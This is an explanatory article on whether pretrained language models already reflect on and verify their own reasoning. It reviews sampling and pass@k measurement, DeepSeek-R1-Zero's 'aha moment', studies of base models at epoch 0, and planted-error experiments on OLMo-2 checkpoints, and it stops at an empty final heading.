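# Reflection and self-verification in pretrained language models: what prompting and repeated sampling reveal about capability

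## What it means for a behaviour to be present but rarely shown

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue text it is given. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns only to predict the next piece of text. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. All later training is called post-training, and it can turn a base model into an assistant that follows instructions or into a reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and often stops along the way to re-examine a step and check a result.

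DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described the habit of stopping to check work as emerging while it trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 2025, although the base model already showed some of this behaviour. A base model may check its work once in a hundred answers, or only when the prompt has a certain form. A tester who tries such a model once may see no checking and wrongly conclude that it cannot check. Here, "latent behaviour" means behaviour that a model rarely shows by default but does show under some prompt, sampling method or number of samples, with no change to its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

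### How a base model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

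p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token affects the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so an unusual opening can lead to an unusual answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Olmo-3-7B, an open base model. Given only a mathematics problem, the model has a probability of about 0.14 of beginning with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". When the researchers supplied that opening and the model continued from it, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 78%.

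The sampler, the program that picks the tokens, divides every logit by a number called the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. Greedy decoding, which testers also call temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. It therefore gives the same answer every time and never shows a behaviour whose first token ranks second, even if sampling would pick that token 40% of the time. Most samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. For the thinking mode of Qwen3, a family of open models, the recommended values are a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95, according to *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening chains of thought.

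A base model continues text, so if the prompt is only a question, the model may add to the question instead of answering it. Testers usually put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved problems, called demonstrations, before the new one.

### What post-training changes

Developers post-train models mainly by training them on example answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes an answer and a verifier returns 1 if the final result is exactly correct (or the code passes its tests) and 0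 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the expected reward, which in effect makes the token sequences of successful answers more probable and those of failed answers less probable. Zero-RL means applying RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on example answers.

RLVR trains a model on its own samples, so it cannot reward a solution that the model never samples. For this reason, many researchers suspect that RLVR mostly sharpens the model, meaning that it shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. Olmo-3-7B fits that description at least in part, since Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the probability of its "Okay" opening from about 0.14 to 0.65. They also point out that seeing a behaviour after post-training does not establish that the model could not produce it before. Nor does finding a behaviour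 in the base model show that training made little difference. If a base model checks its work once in a thousand answers and its trained version does so every time, the trained version is a very different tool, even if nothing in its answers is new.

A model labelled "base" may already have been trained on worked reasoning, because many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a stage on selected data that often includes it. Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining followed by 280 billion tokens aimed at reasoning and agentic interaction. Yandex released the resulting open model as a base model. Reflection in such a model is weak evidence that models can learn it from ordinary web text.

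### Reflection and self-verification

Reflection means going back over earlier reasoning, one's own or someone else's, to judge it and perhaps revise it. A model working out a taxi fare might write, "I added the booking fee for every kilometre, but it applies only once, so the total is too high."

Self-verification is the part of reflection in which a model checks whether its own step or answer is correct. For example, a model solving an equation might write, "That gives x = 7. Putting it back in, 3 × 7 + 4 = 25, which is what the equation requires."

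Researchers define reflection differently. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) reduces it to its simplest form, in which the model marks each step as correct or incorrect and may retry those it marked incorrect. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a language model to classify reasoning steps under a strict rule. A step counts as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it, so calculations and announcements of the next step do not count. This rule excludes many steps that aren't reflection, but it probably also misses real checks. For example, a model can verify its answer by substituting it back into the equation without comment, which looks like ordinary arithmetic.

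### Words of doubt, corrected errors and correct answers

When someone says reflection is "already there" in a base model, they may mean that the model writes words of doubt, that it corrects errors, or that it produces a correct solution if sampled enough times. These claims are largely independent, so each needs its own evidence.

Words of doubt can be measured by counting them. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searches the output for a list of phrases such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "try again". In answers to MATH-500 problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, "wait" alone made up about 97% of the hits, so the measure came close to counting one word. Such words are often a sign of reflection, but they don't prove it. Sometimes the text that follows only confirms what came before. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression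 of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a second language model to pick out these confirming passages, and found that when a sentence in them began with "But", the next word was "wait" in 38% of cases.

To claim that a model corrects errors, a researcher needs to start with a known error. The model must identify that error, replace it with something correct and carry the correction through to the answer. A model that revises everything will fix some errors but also introduce new ones, so the researcher should, as a control, count how often the model abandons correct reasoning and how often it would have reached the right answer by starting over.

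Showing that a model sometimes produces a correct solution requires many samples and a reliable check of the final answers. This does not establish that the model reflected, since it may have reached the solution without checking or revising its work, or that its reasoning was sound.

One example shows how much the three can differ. Yue and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to the hardest questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and reproduced a correct one from the base model Qwen2.5-7B as a case of reflective behaviour. In the problem, 195 residents of a town own a ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a spade and all 900 own sweets; 437 own exactly two of these and 234 exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four.

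The model sets up the right equation but adds wrongly and gets a negative number of residents. It writes that this is impossible and that there must be an error. A second attempt ends in a contradiction, which it also notices. On the third attempt, it returns to its first equation and gets the correct answer, 73, but only because two errors of equal size cancel out. It uses 1,924 instead of 2,024 as the sum of the four ownership figures, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The model's expressions of doubt are justified, since something was wrong each time, but it never finds its mistake in the addition. A count of correct final answers still records this as a success.

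The obvious remedy is to read the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did for some questions in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They took the 25 questions that the base model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time, and judged that 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Using another model to check the reasoning is less reliable. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) altered one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answers unchanged. Three language models acting as judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals.

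### Counting rare successes

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a given number of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised coverage on a set of real software faults from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The model they used had already been through post-training.

The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. One could draw k answers per problem and look, but the result would jump about from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that has since become standard. For one problem it is

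pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of answers drawn, c is how many of them are correct, and k is the number of attempts that the score allows (k may not exceed n). C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only wrong answers. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k answers includes no correct one. The tester subtracts it from one and averages over all problems.

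If exactly one of 200 answers is correct and k = 100, a random sample of 100 answers contains the correct one half of the time, and the formula gives 50%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed success rate c/n, gives 39%. Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut is biased; averaged over many runs, it underestimates the true value.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it answers, and its answers are independent. The probability that 100 answers all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so at least one is correct about 63% of the time. With 256 answers, this rises to about 92%. If the chance per answer is only 0.1%, 256 answers include a correct one about 23% of the time. A model with a 1.2% chance per answer would still fail all 256 times in about one run out of twenty, so 256 failures do not show that the chance is zero.

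Chen and colleagues tested Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, on 164 small programming problems. For three problems printed in the paper, a single answer passed the tests with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one sample per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100). How much pass@k grows with k depends on how the successes are spread across problems. A model with a 10% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@256 of practically 100%. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest scores 10% on both.

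Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer among the k samples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a second version of Codex on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick the best of 100. Picking the sample with the highest average token probability solved only 44.5%, so a user without the tests would have missed most of the gain.

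Lucky guesses are the other problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses uniformly at random has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts, a number researchers do use. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends keeping k, the number of attempts, between 2 and 32. This limits lucky guesses but misses genuine solutions that the model rarely produces. Language models don't guess uniformly, and guessing hardly helps on programming tasks with decent tests. But researchers still dispute what it means that some base models overtake their trained versions when k is large.

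### Two precedents

The idea that a base model may be capable of more than its default answers show is older than reasoning models. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave models no worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. With this method, PaLM 540B, a base model from Google, improved from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The paper's better-known figures, 17.7% to 78.7% on another arithmetic set, come from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so they are weak evidence about base models.

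A sentence in the prompt is still an outside hint, and Wang and Zhou (2024) removed it in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They gave the model the question between "Q:" and "A:", then continued greedily from each of the ten most probable first tokens instead of only the top one. In one example, a customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with 40% off every second glass. The greedy answer is $60, with no working shown. The path from a much less likely first token sets out the calculation and reaches the correct answer, $64.

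The method, chain-of-thought decoding, also has to choose among the ten paths without an answer key. At each token of the final answer, it measures the difference in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely, and it keeps the path with the largest average difference. In the example, the path that included the working scored 0.994, and none of the direct answers scored above 0.06. On GSM8K, the method raised the accuracy of the pretrained PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%.

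Ordinary sampling did much less. A majority vote over ten samples gave 40.6%, because the model was so likely to answer immediately that most samples began the same way. Only the first token of the worked solution was rare, and the working that followed was ordinary and competent. Drawing more samples is a slow way to get such a rare first token.

The gains shrank as the tasks got longer. When the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four flips, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Wang and Zhou report that correct chains could be found when a solution took one or two steps, but that the model began to struggle from three steps onwards. Both precedents concern step-by-step working, and neither tested whether the model goes back and checks that working.

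### A score belongs to a model, a prompt and a budget

Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the best performance it is capable of, and the sampling budget is how many answers the tester draws and how long each may be. Both enter into every score. Yandex ran the same base models on the same programming problems (LiveCodeBench v5-6) under different conditions, with these results:

| Base model | One worked example, temperature 0, one attempt | No example, temperature 1.0, one attempt | No example, temperature 1.0, eight attempts |
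|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 50.5% | 60.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.4% | 51.9% | 82.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 50.4% | 34.7% | 59.8% |

The three models score about the same when the prompt includes a worked example. Without one, the top model leads the bottom one by almost 26 points on a single attempt, and Nvidia's Nemotron loses nearly a third of its score. The top model is Yandex's own, so its lead calls for some caution, but Nemotron's drop does not depend on that lead. Yandex found that demonstrations can limit the length of reasoning on harder problems, and that base models often make formatting errors without them. The same example may therefore help one model and hinder another.

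The temperature also matters, and the best value depends on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, where variety helps. The token limit matters as well, because an answer cut off before it reaches a final result counts as wrong. Taşaltı and colleagues report that raising this limit changed pass@64 by more than fifty points.

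The prompt can determine whether a capability appears at all. Yandex left DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base out of its zero-shot comparison because the scores stayed close to zero in every setting it tried. With one worked example in the prompt, the model solved 38.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

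## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the reflection its base model already showed

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by zero-RL from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described the model's reflection as arising "spontaneously".

### What DeepSeek measured

DeepSeek put every question into the same prompt template, which describes an assistant that first reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. The template does not ask for reflection, because DeepSeek wanted to see what the model would do without that instruction. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct results and proper use of the tags. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scored each answer by comparing its reward with the group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose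 from 15.6% to 71.0%, and answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

In January, the evidence for reflection was this growth in length and one example. An intermediate version of the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this the model's "aha moment", and other researchers adopted the name. But the algebra shown before this is correct, and the new attempt begins with the same step, squaring both sides. DeepSeek abridged the rest, so readers cannot tell whether the model had made an error or went on to correct one. After peer review, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

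A later version of the paper adds word counts. Three experts each suggested words that signal reflection, and DeepSeek merged their suggestions into a list that includes "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

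DeepSeek does not mention correcting these counts for length, which matters because the answers also grew. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 questions from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 was drawn. Correct answers averaged 4,965 characters from R1-Zero and 621 from the base model. Answers eight times as long could contain five to seven times as many uses of "but" and "check" without either word becoming more common per page. The late jump in "wait" is harder to explain by length.

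Length is weak evidence of reflection. GRPO normally divides an answer's influence on training by its number of tokens, so each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a 100-token one. This favours long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with a second normalisation, while training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba. The model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than under ordinary GRPO, and its reward still rose. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers may have been a side effect of the algorithm.

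### Open base models at "epoch 0"

The same group had already published a pilot study, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), on 7 February 2025. They looked for reflection at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning, in three Qwen2.5 models (Math-1.5B, Math-7B and the general 7B), Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

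They tried two templates, DeepSeek's and a chat-style one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box. They kept DeepSeek's for DeepSeek-Math and Llama and the chat-style one for the other models, because each model followed instructions better that way. They then sampled eight answers to each of 500 MATH questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, with a top-p of 0.9. They searched the resulting 40,000 answers per model for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again".

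Every model except Llama produced such phrases. The Qwen2.5 models did so most often, and higher temperatures generally brought more reflection. In a blog post on their small replication of R1-Zero, Zeng, Huang and colleagues had reported an "aha moment" after a few steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Liu and colleagues gave the post's example question to the base model, and it already corrected its own reasoning.

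The reflection often did not help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B sometimes confirmed a correct result or fixed a wrong one, but in one answer it changed a correct x = 12 to x = 4, and in another it kept rechecking without reaching a result. Liu and colleagues call reflection "superficial" when it ends in a wrong answer or none. They also report that most reflective phrases from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B occurred in incorrect answers.

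That last finding is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems. Liu and colleagues later measured this model's accuracy on MATH-500 at 33% with the chat-style template. If roughly two thirds of its answers are wrong, we should expect most occurrences of any phrase to be in wrong answers. A fairer test would compare the rate of reflection in correct answers with the rate in wrong answers.

### The base model of R1-Zero

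The pilot study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that mattered most for DeepSeek's claim. Liu and colleagues tested it in their March paper on 500 MATH questions, using DeepSeek's own template. The model wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning.

The examples vary in quality. In a question about Pascal's triangle, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of elements in the first n rows. In a word problem about dog walkers, it finds that its equation has no valid solution and proposes to look for an error. The "Aha!" example is less impressive because it introduces a new idea rather than a check, and the model appears to misapply a trigonometric identity in the same line.

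Liu and colleagues plot the frequency of reflection but don't give a number, and describe it as "a decent amount". They count a question if at least one of its eight answers contains reflection, so the share of questions can be much higher than the share of answers. If 5% of answers contained reflection, independently of one another, about 34% of questions would count.

Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so DeepSeek was right that reflection increased during training, but the training did not create it. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, does not seem to have been tuned for chat. Without a template, it was the least likely of the tested models to answer a question rather than continue the text, and Liu and colleagues consider it a nearly pure base model. Its pretraining data may still have included worked reasoning.

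### How keyword lists and model judges err

For the March paper, Liu and colleagues searched for fifteen phrases, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "double-check". They left out "wait" and "try again" because these produced too many false alarms, but some false alarms remained. One model, looking for a multiple of 23, wrote that it would increase k and "check again", which describes continuing a search, not reviewing earlier work. A list also misses reflection that is worded differently. None of the fifteen phrases appears in the lines that Liu and colleagues printed from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

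They therefore also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each answer contained reflection. This method can detect checks that use none of the listed phrases, but it also makes mistakes, especially on long answers. One model, asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4, tried 496, found that it was not divisible by 3, and moved on to 492. The judge counted this as reflection, although the model was only going through candidates. The judge's instruction to count reflection "at any level" probably encouraged such errors.

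The final figures combine the two methods so that each filters out the other's false positives. However, they may exclude reflection that only the judge detects.

### What the template alone changed

The choice of template also affected accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5-Math base models the same problems in four prompt formats, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The averages below cover five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500.

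| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat-style template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Question only | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

The 7B model solved none of the MATH-500 problems with DeepSeek's template, but 69% of them when given only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answered more readily with DeepSeek's template than without one.

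Such differences distort estimates of what reinforcement learning adds. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with DeepSeek's template, with the chat-style template and with no template. Given suitable training questions, it averaged about 40% each time. That is a gain of about 32 points over the model's starting score with DeepSeek's template, but about 7 over its starting score with no template. Much of the 32-point gain came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

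### Whether reflective answers were more accurate

Liu and colleagues also tested whether reflection helped R1-Zero itself. They took questions for which at least one of eight answers contained reflection, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others.

Comparing answers to the same question was sensible because harder problems may prompt more reflection. Suppose a model reflects in 10 of 100 answers to an easy question and is right 90% of the time with or without reflection. On a hard question, it reflects in 90 of 100 answers, and reflection raises its accuracy from 20% to 30%. Pooling the two questions gives an accuracy of 36% for reflective answers and 83% for the others, even though reflection didn't lower accuracy on either question.

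Analyzing each question separately removes this problem but leaves a similar one, since a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts at a question succeed without reflection. The other 40 contain an error that prompts the model to reflect, and it corrects 15 of them. The reflective answers are then right 37.5% of the time and the others are always right, even though reflection raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 75. Ties also count as "no more accurate", and reflection can improve accuracy only slightly on questions that R1-Zero nearly always solves.

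The finding is therefore consistent with reflection helping, hurting or having no effect. Liu and colleagues conclude only that reflection does not necessarily imply higher accuracy, and they allow that it may have helped the model explore during training. Measuring its effect would require an intervention, such as continuing the same partial answer with and without a check.

### Models in which reflection rose during training

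Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning plays a larger role. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models, training each on about 8,000 mathematics problems and rewarding only correct answers. They consider keywords a poor indicator of reflection, so they used GPT-4o to label behaviours in the models' answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. These behaviours included verification and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another).

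In the base model Mistral-Small-24B, these two behaviours rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of answers. Verification also rose about three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed strong reasoning behaviours from the start and changed little. Studies that use only Qwen models can therefore understate the importance of reinforcement learning for reflection.

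The near-zero share of answers showing reflection in Mistral-Small-24B before training does not establish Zeng and colleagues' claim that reflection emerged from scratch. They sampled eight answers per question during training, so one pass through 8,000 problems yields 64,000 answers. If the base model verified its work once in a thousand answers, the training algorithm would still have about 64 instances to reinforce.

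In *SRPO* (2025), the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese company Kuaishou reported a similar rise. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek's template and counted answers that contained any phrase from three groups: rechecking ("reexamine"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe") and exploration ("another way"). They saw little reflection early in training and a clear increase later. Without being asked, the model also began to write code that checked its mathematical solutions.

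This seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues, who saw little change in the same base model. The training data, prompts and measures all differed. *SRPO* counts any answer that contains a single "but" or "maybe", which becomes more likely as answers grow longer, whereas Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify particular behaviours. The examples of the model using code to check its work are better evidence of a real change than the word counts.

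Reflection did not always improve as it became more frequent. Liu and colleagues had suggested in their pilot study that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into useful reflection. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, also applied zero-RL to Qwen2.5-32B and found that harmful revisions were still common during training. The model would reach a correct result, then reflect and replace it with a wrong one, which the team called an "Oops Moment".

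## Planting errors in the reasoning of half-trained models

A test of whether a model corrects errors has to start from a known error. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (April 2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI gave partly trained base models a problem and some reasoning with a planted error that led to a wrong answer. They then added the word "Wait," and let the models continue.

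In one problem, a man buys a radiator from a junk shop for 80% off the $400 price of a new one, then pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours to install it. The supplied reasoning has the correct amounts for the radiator ($80) and the labour ($150), but gives the total as $80. A model with 7 billion weights, about 9% of the way through the first stage of its pretraining, continued: "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" After writing that it had forgotten the mechanic, it added the two amounts and gave the correct total, $230.

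### Where the models and the errors came from

The model in this example belongs to OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Shah and colleagues tested 40 of them, from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The checkpoints had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens. Shah and colleagues estimated pretraining compute as 6nt, where n is the number of weights and t is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, the largest run used about 700 times as much compute as the smallest.

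All 40 checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, so the mid-training that follows cannot explain any reflection they show. The web text used in the first stage may still include people correcting each other's solutions.

Shah and colleagues built two versions of each of six datasets. The errors in the "situational reflection" version came from another source, usually a different model. Those in the "self-reflection" version came from the tested model's own failed attempts.

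| Dataset | Task | Items with planted errors | Items with the model's own errors (7B, 13B, 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle | 6,511 | 712, 988, 588 |
| CruxEval-I | Find an input that gives a program's output | 605 | 276, 260, 181 |
| CruxEval-O | Predict a program's output | 704 | 310, 313, 243 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 9,070 | 140, 129, 68 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | The same, with faulty questions removed or fixed | 8,223 | 113, 106, 50 |
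| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2,961 | 41, 83, 51 |

For the word problems, DeepSeek-V3 turned each published solution into a short Python program, introduced an error and turned the program back into prose. The seven possible changes were multiplying a starting number, altering the first or last calculation, omitting the first or last step, and adding an unnecessary step near the beginning or after the answer. The researchers discarded any item whose final answer stayed the same.

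The other datasets needed different methods. For the programming tasks, GPT-4o wrote reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The researchers ran the code to confirm that the answer was wrong, and removed reasoning that mentioned the correct answer or admitted a mistake. For BIG-Bench Hard, they used DeepSeek-V3's own mistakes where it had made any, and otherwise asked it to argue for a wrong answer. The TriviaQA items include only a misleading passage on a similar subject and the wrong answer that goes with it, with no faulty reasoning.

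The researchers ran every checkpoint on the original questions to collect the model's own errors. They kept only the questions that all checkpoints of the same size had answered wrongly, so that they could test each checkpoint on the same questions. They then showed each checkpoint its own wrong answer, followed by "Wait,".

A base model can't reliably distinguish its own text from other text in its prompt, although it may assign its own text a higher probability. The two versions therefore differ mainly in the kind of error and the difficulty of the questions, so a gap between their results doesn't by itself show that models are worse at detecting their own errors.

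### Explicit and implicit reflection

Shah and colleagues define explicit reflection as text that, by its meaning, recognises and addresses a mistake in the earlier reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right. In implicit reflection, the model reaches the correct answer without pointing out a mistake. Every correct answer therefore counts as reflection of one kind or the other. The researchers stipulate this because they consider it consistent with the everyday meaning of the word.

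They used DeepSeek-V3 to detect explicit reflection, giving it a description and two to four examples. To test this classifier, 24 people labelled 360 model outputs, with two people judging each. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain explicit reflection, and recall is the share of explicit reflections that the classifier finds.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CruxEval-O | 0.98 | 0.76 |
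| GSM8K | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The classifier rarely raised a false alarm but missed between 24% and 39% of explicit reflections. The researchers accept this because it makes them undercount explicit reflection rather than overcount it. The misses also raise the implicit count, since a correct answer with a missed explicit reflection is counted as implicit.

### What the checkpoints did

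Testing 40 checkpoints on six datasets gave 240 pairs. In 231 of them, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error, and all nine exceptions were on CruxEval-I. Checkpoints recovered from at least one of their own errors in 154 pairs.

The researchers also calculated the Pearson correlation between performance and the logarithm of pretraining compute, which rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and near 0 if there is no linear trend.

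| Dataset | Checkpoints with a recovery: planted / own errors | Correlation of accuracy with compute: planted / own | Correlation of explicit reflection rate with compute: planted / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 / 35 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.88 |
| CruxEval-I | 31 / 21 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| CruxEval-O | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.38 | 0.78 / 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 / 28 | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.84 / 0.75 |
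| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 / 26 | 0.84 / 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 / 22 | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.73 |

The correlation between the amount of pretraining and accuracy averages 0.76 for planted errors but only 0.36 for the models' own errors. On their own errors, models with more pretraining did tend to state more often that something was wrong, and the correlation with the rate of explicit reflection averages 0.72. Shah and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the selection of questions, since every checkpoint of that size had already failed them. On CruxEval-I, they found that models began to point out their own errors well before they could correct them.

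A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep it is. Accuracy that climbs steadily from 1% to 3% can have the same correlation as accuracy that climbs from 10% to 60%.

The researchers repeated the planted-error tests on six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and accuracy rose with size. These were finished base models, so the result does not show when during training the behaviour appears.

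### What the word "Wait" contributed

In the next experiment, the researchers compared three endings to the flawed reasoning on GSM8K-Platinum. They added nothing in condition A and "Wait," in the main condition. In condition B, they added "Wait, I made a mistake", telling the model that there was an error.

Even without a trigger, later checkpoints recovered more often. Accuracy with "Wait," fell between the other two conditions, and Shah and colleagues found that they could describe it with a weighted average:

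acc_Wait = e × acc_B + (1 − e) × i_acc_A

Here e is the share of "Wait," answers with explicit reflection, acc_B is the accuracy in condition B, and i_acc_A is the accuracy from implicit reflection in condition A. If e is 0.4, acc_B is 0.6 and i_acc_A is 0.2, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. If a later checkpoint reflects explicitly in 70% of its answers and the other two numbers stay the same, accuracy rises to 0.48. On this account, "Wait," works because it sometimes leads the model to write that there is a mistake, and the model is then about as accurate as when it is given that statement.

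An experiment in an appendix suggests why a trigger is useful. The researchers followed the flawed reasoning with either the correct answer or the wrong answer that the reasoning led to, and measured perplexity, which is lower for text the model gives a higher probability. Perplexity was generally lower for the wrong answer because it agreed with the reasoning. The gap narrowed during pretraining and almost vanished at some 32B checkpoints.

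Shah and colleagues conclude that explicit reflection causes the improvement. They varied the ending while keeping the problems the same, so the added word causes the difference in accuracy between conditions. But they did not control which answers contained explicit reflection. If the model reflects mainly on problems that are easy for it, those answers will be more accurate than acc_B, which is an average over all problems, and the remaining answers will be less accurate than the formula assumes. These two errors can partly cancel, so the formula could fit well even if the model reflects mainly on easy problems.

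Condition B also gives the model information it would not normally have. Every item contains an error, so a model that always wrote "I made a mistake" would always be right. The dataset cannot measure how often a model would reject sound reasoning. Signal-detection tests, which mix sound and flawed reasoning, can distinguish real error detection from a habit of objecting.

### How little a recovery requires

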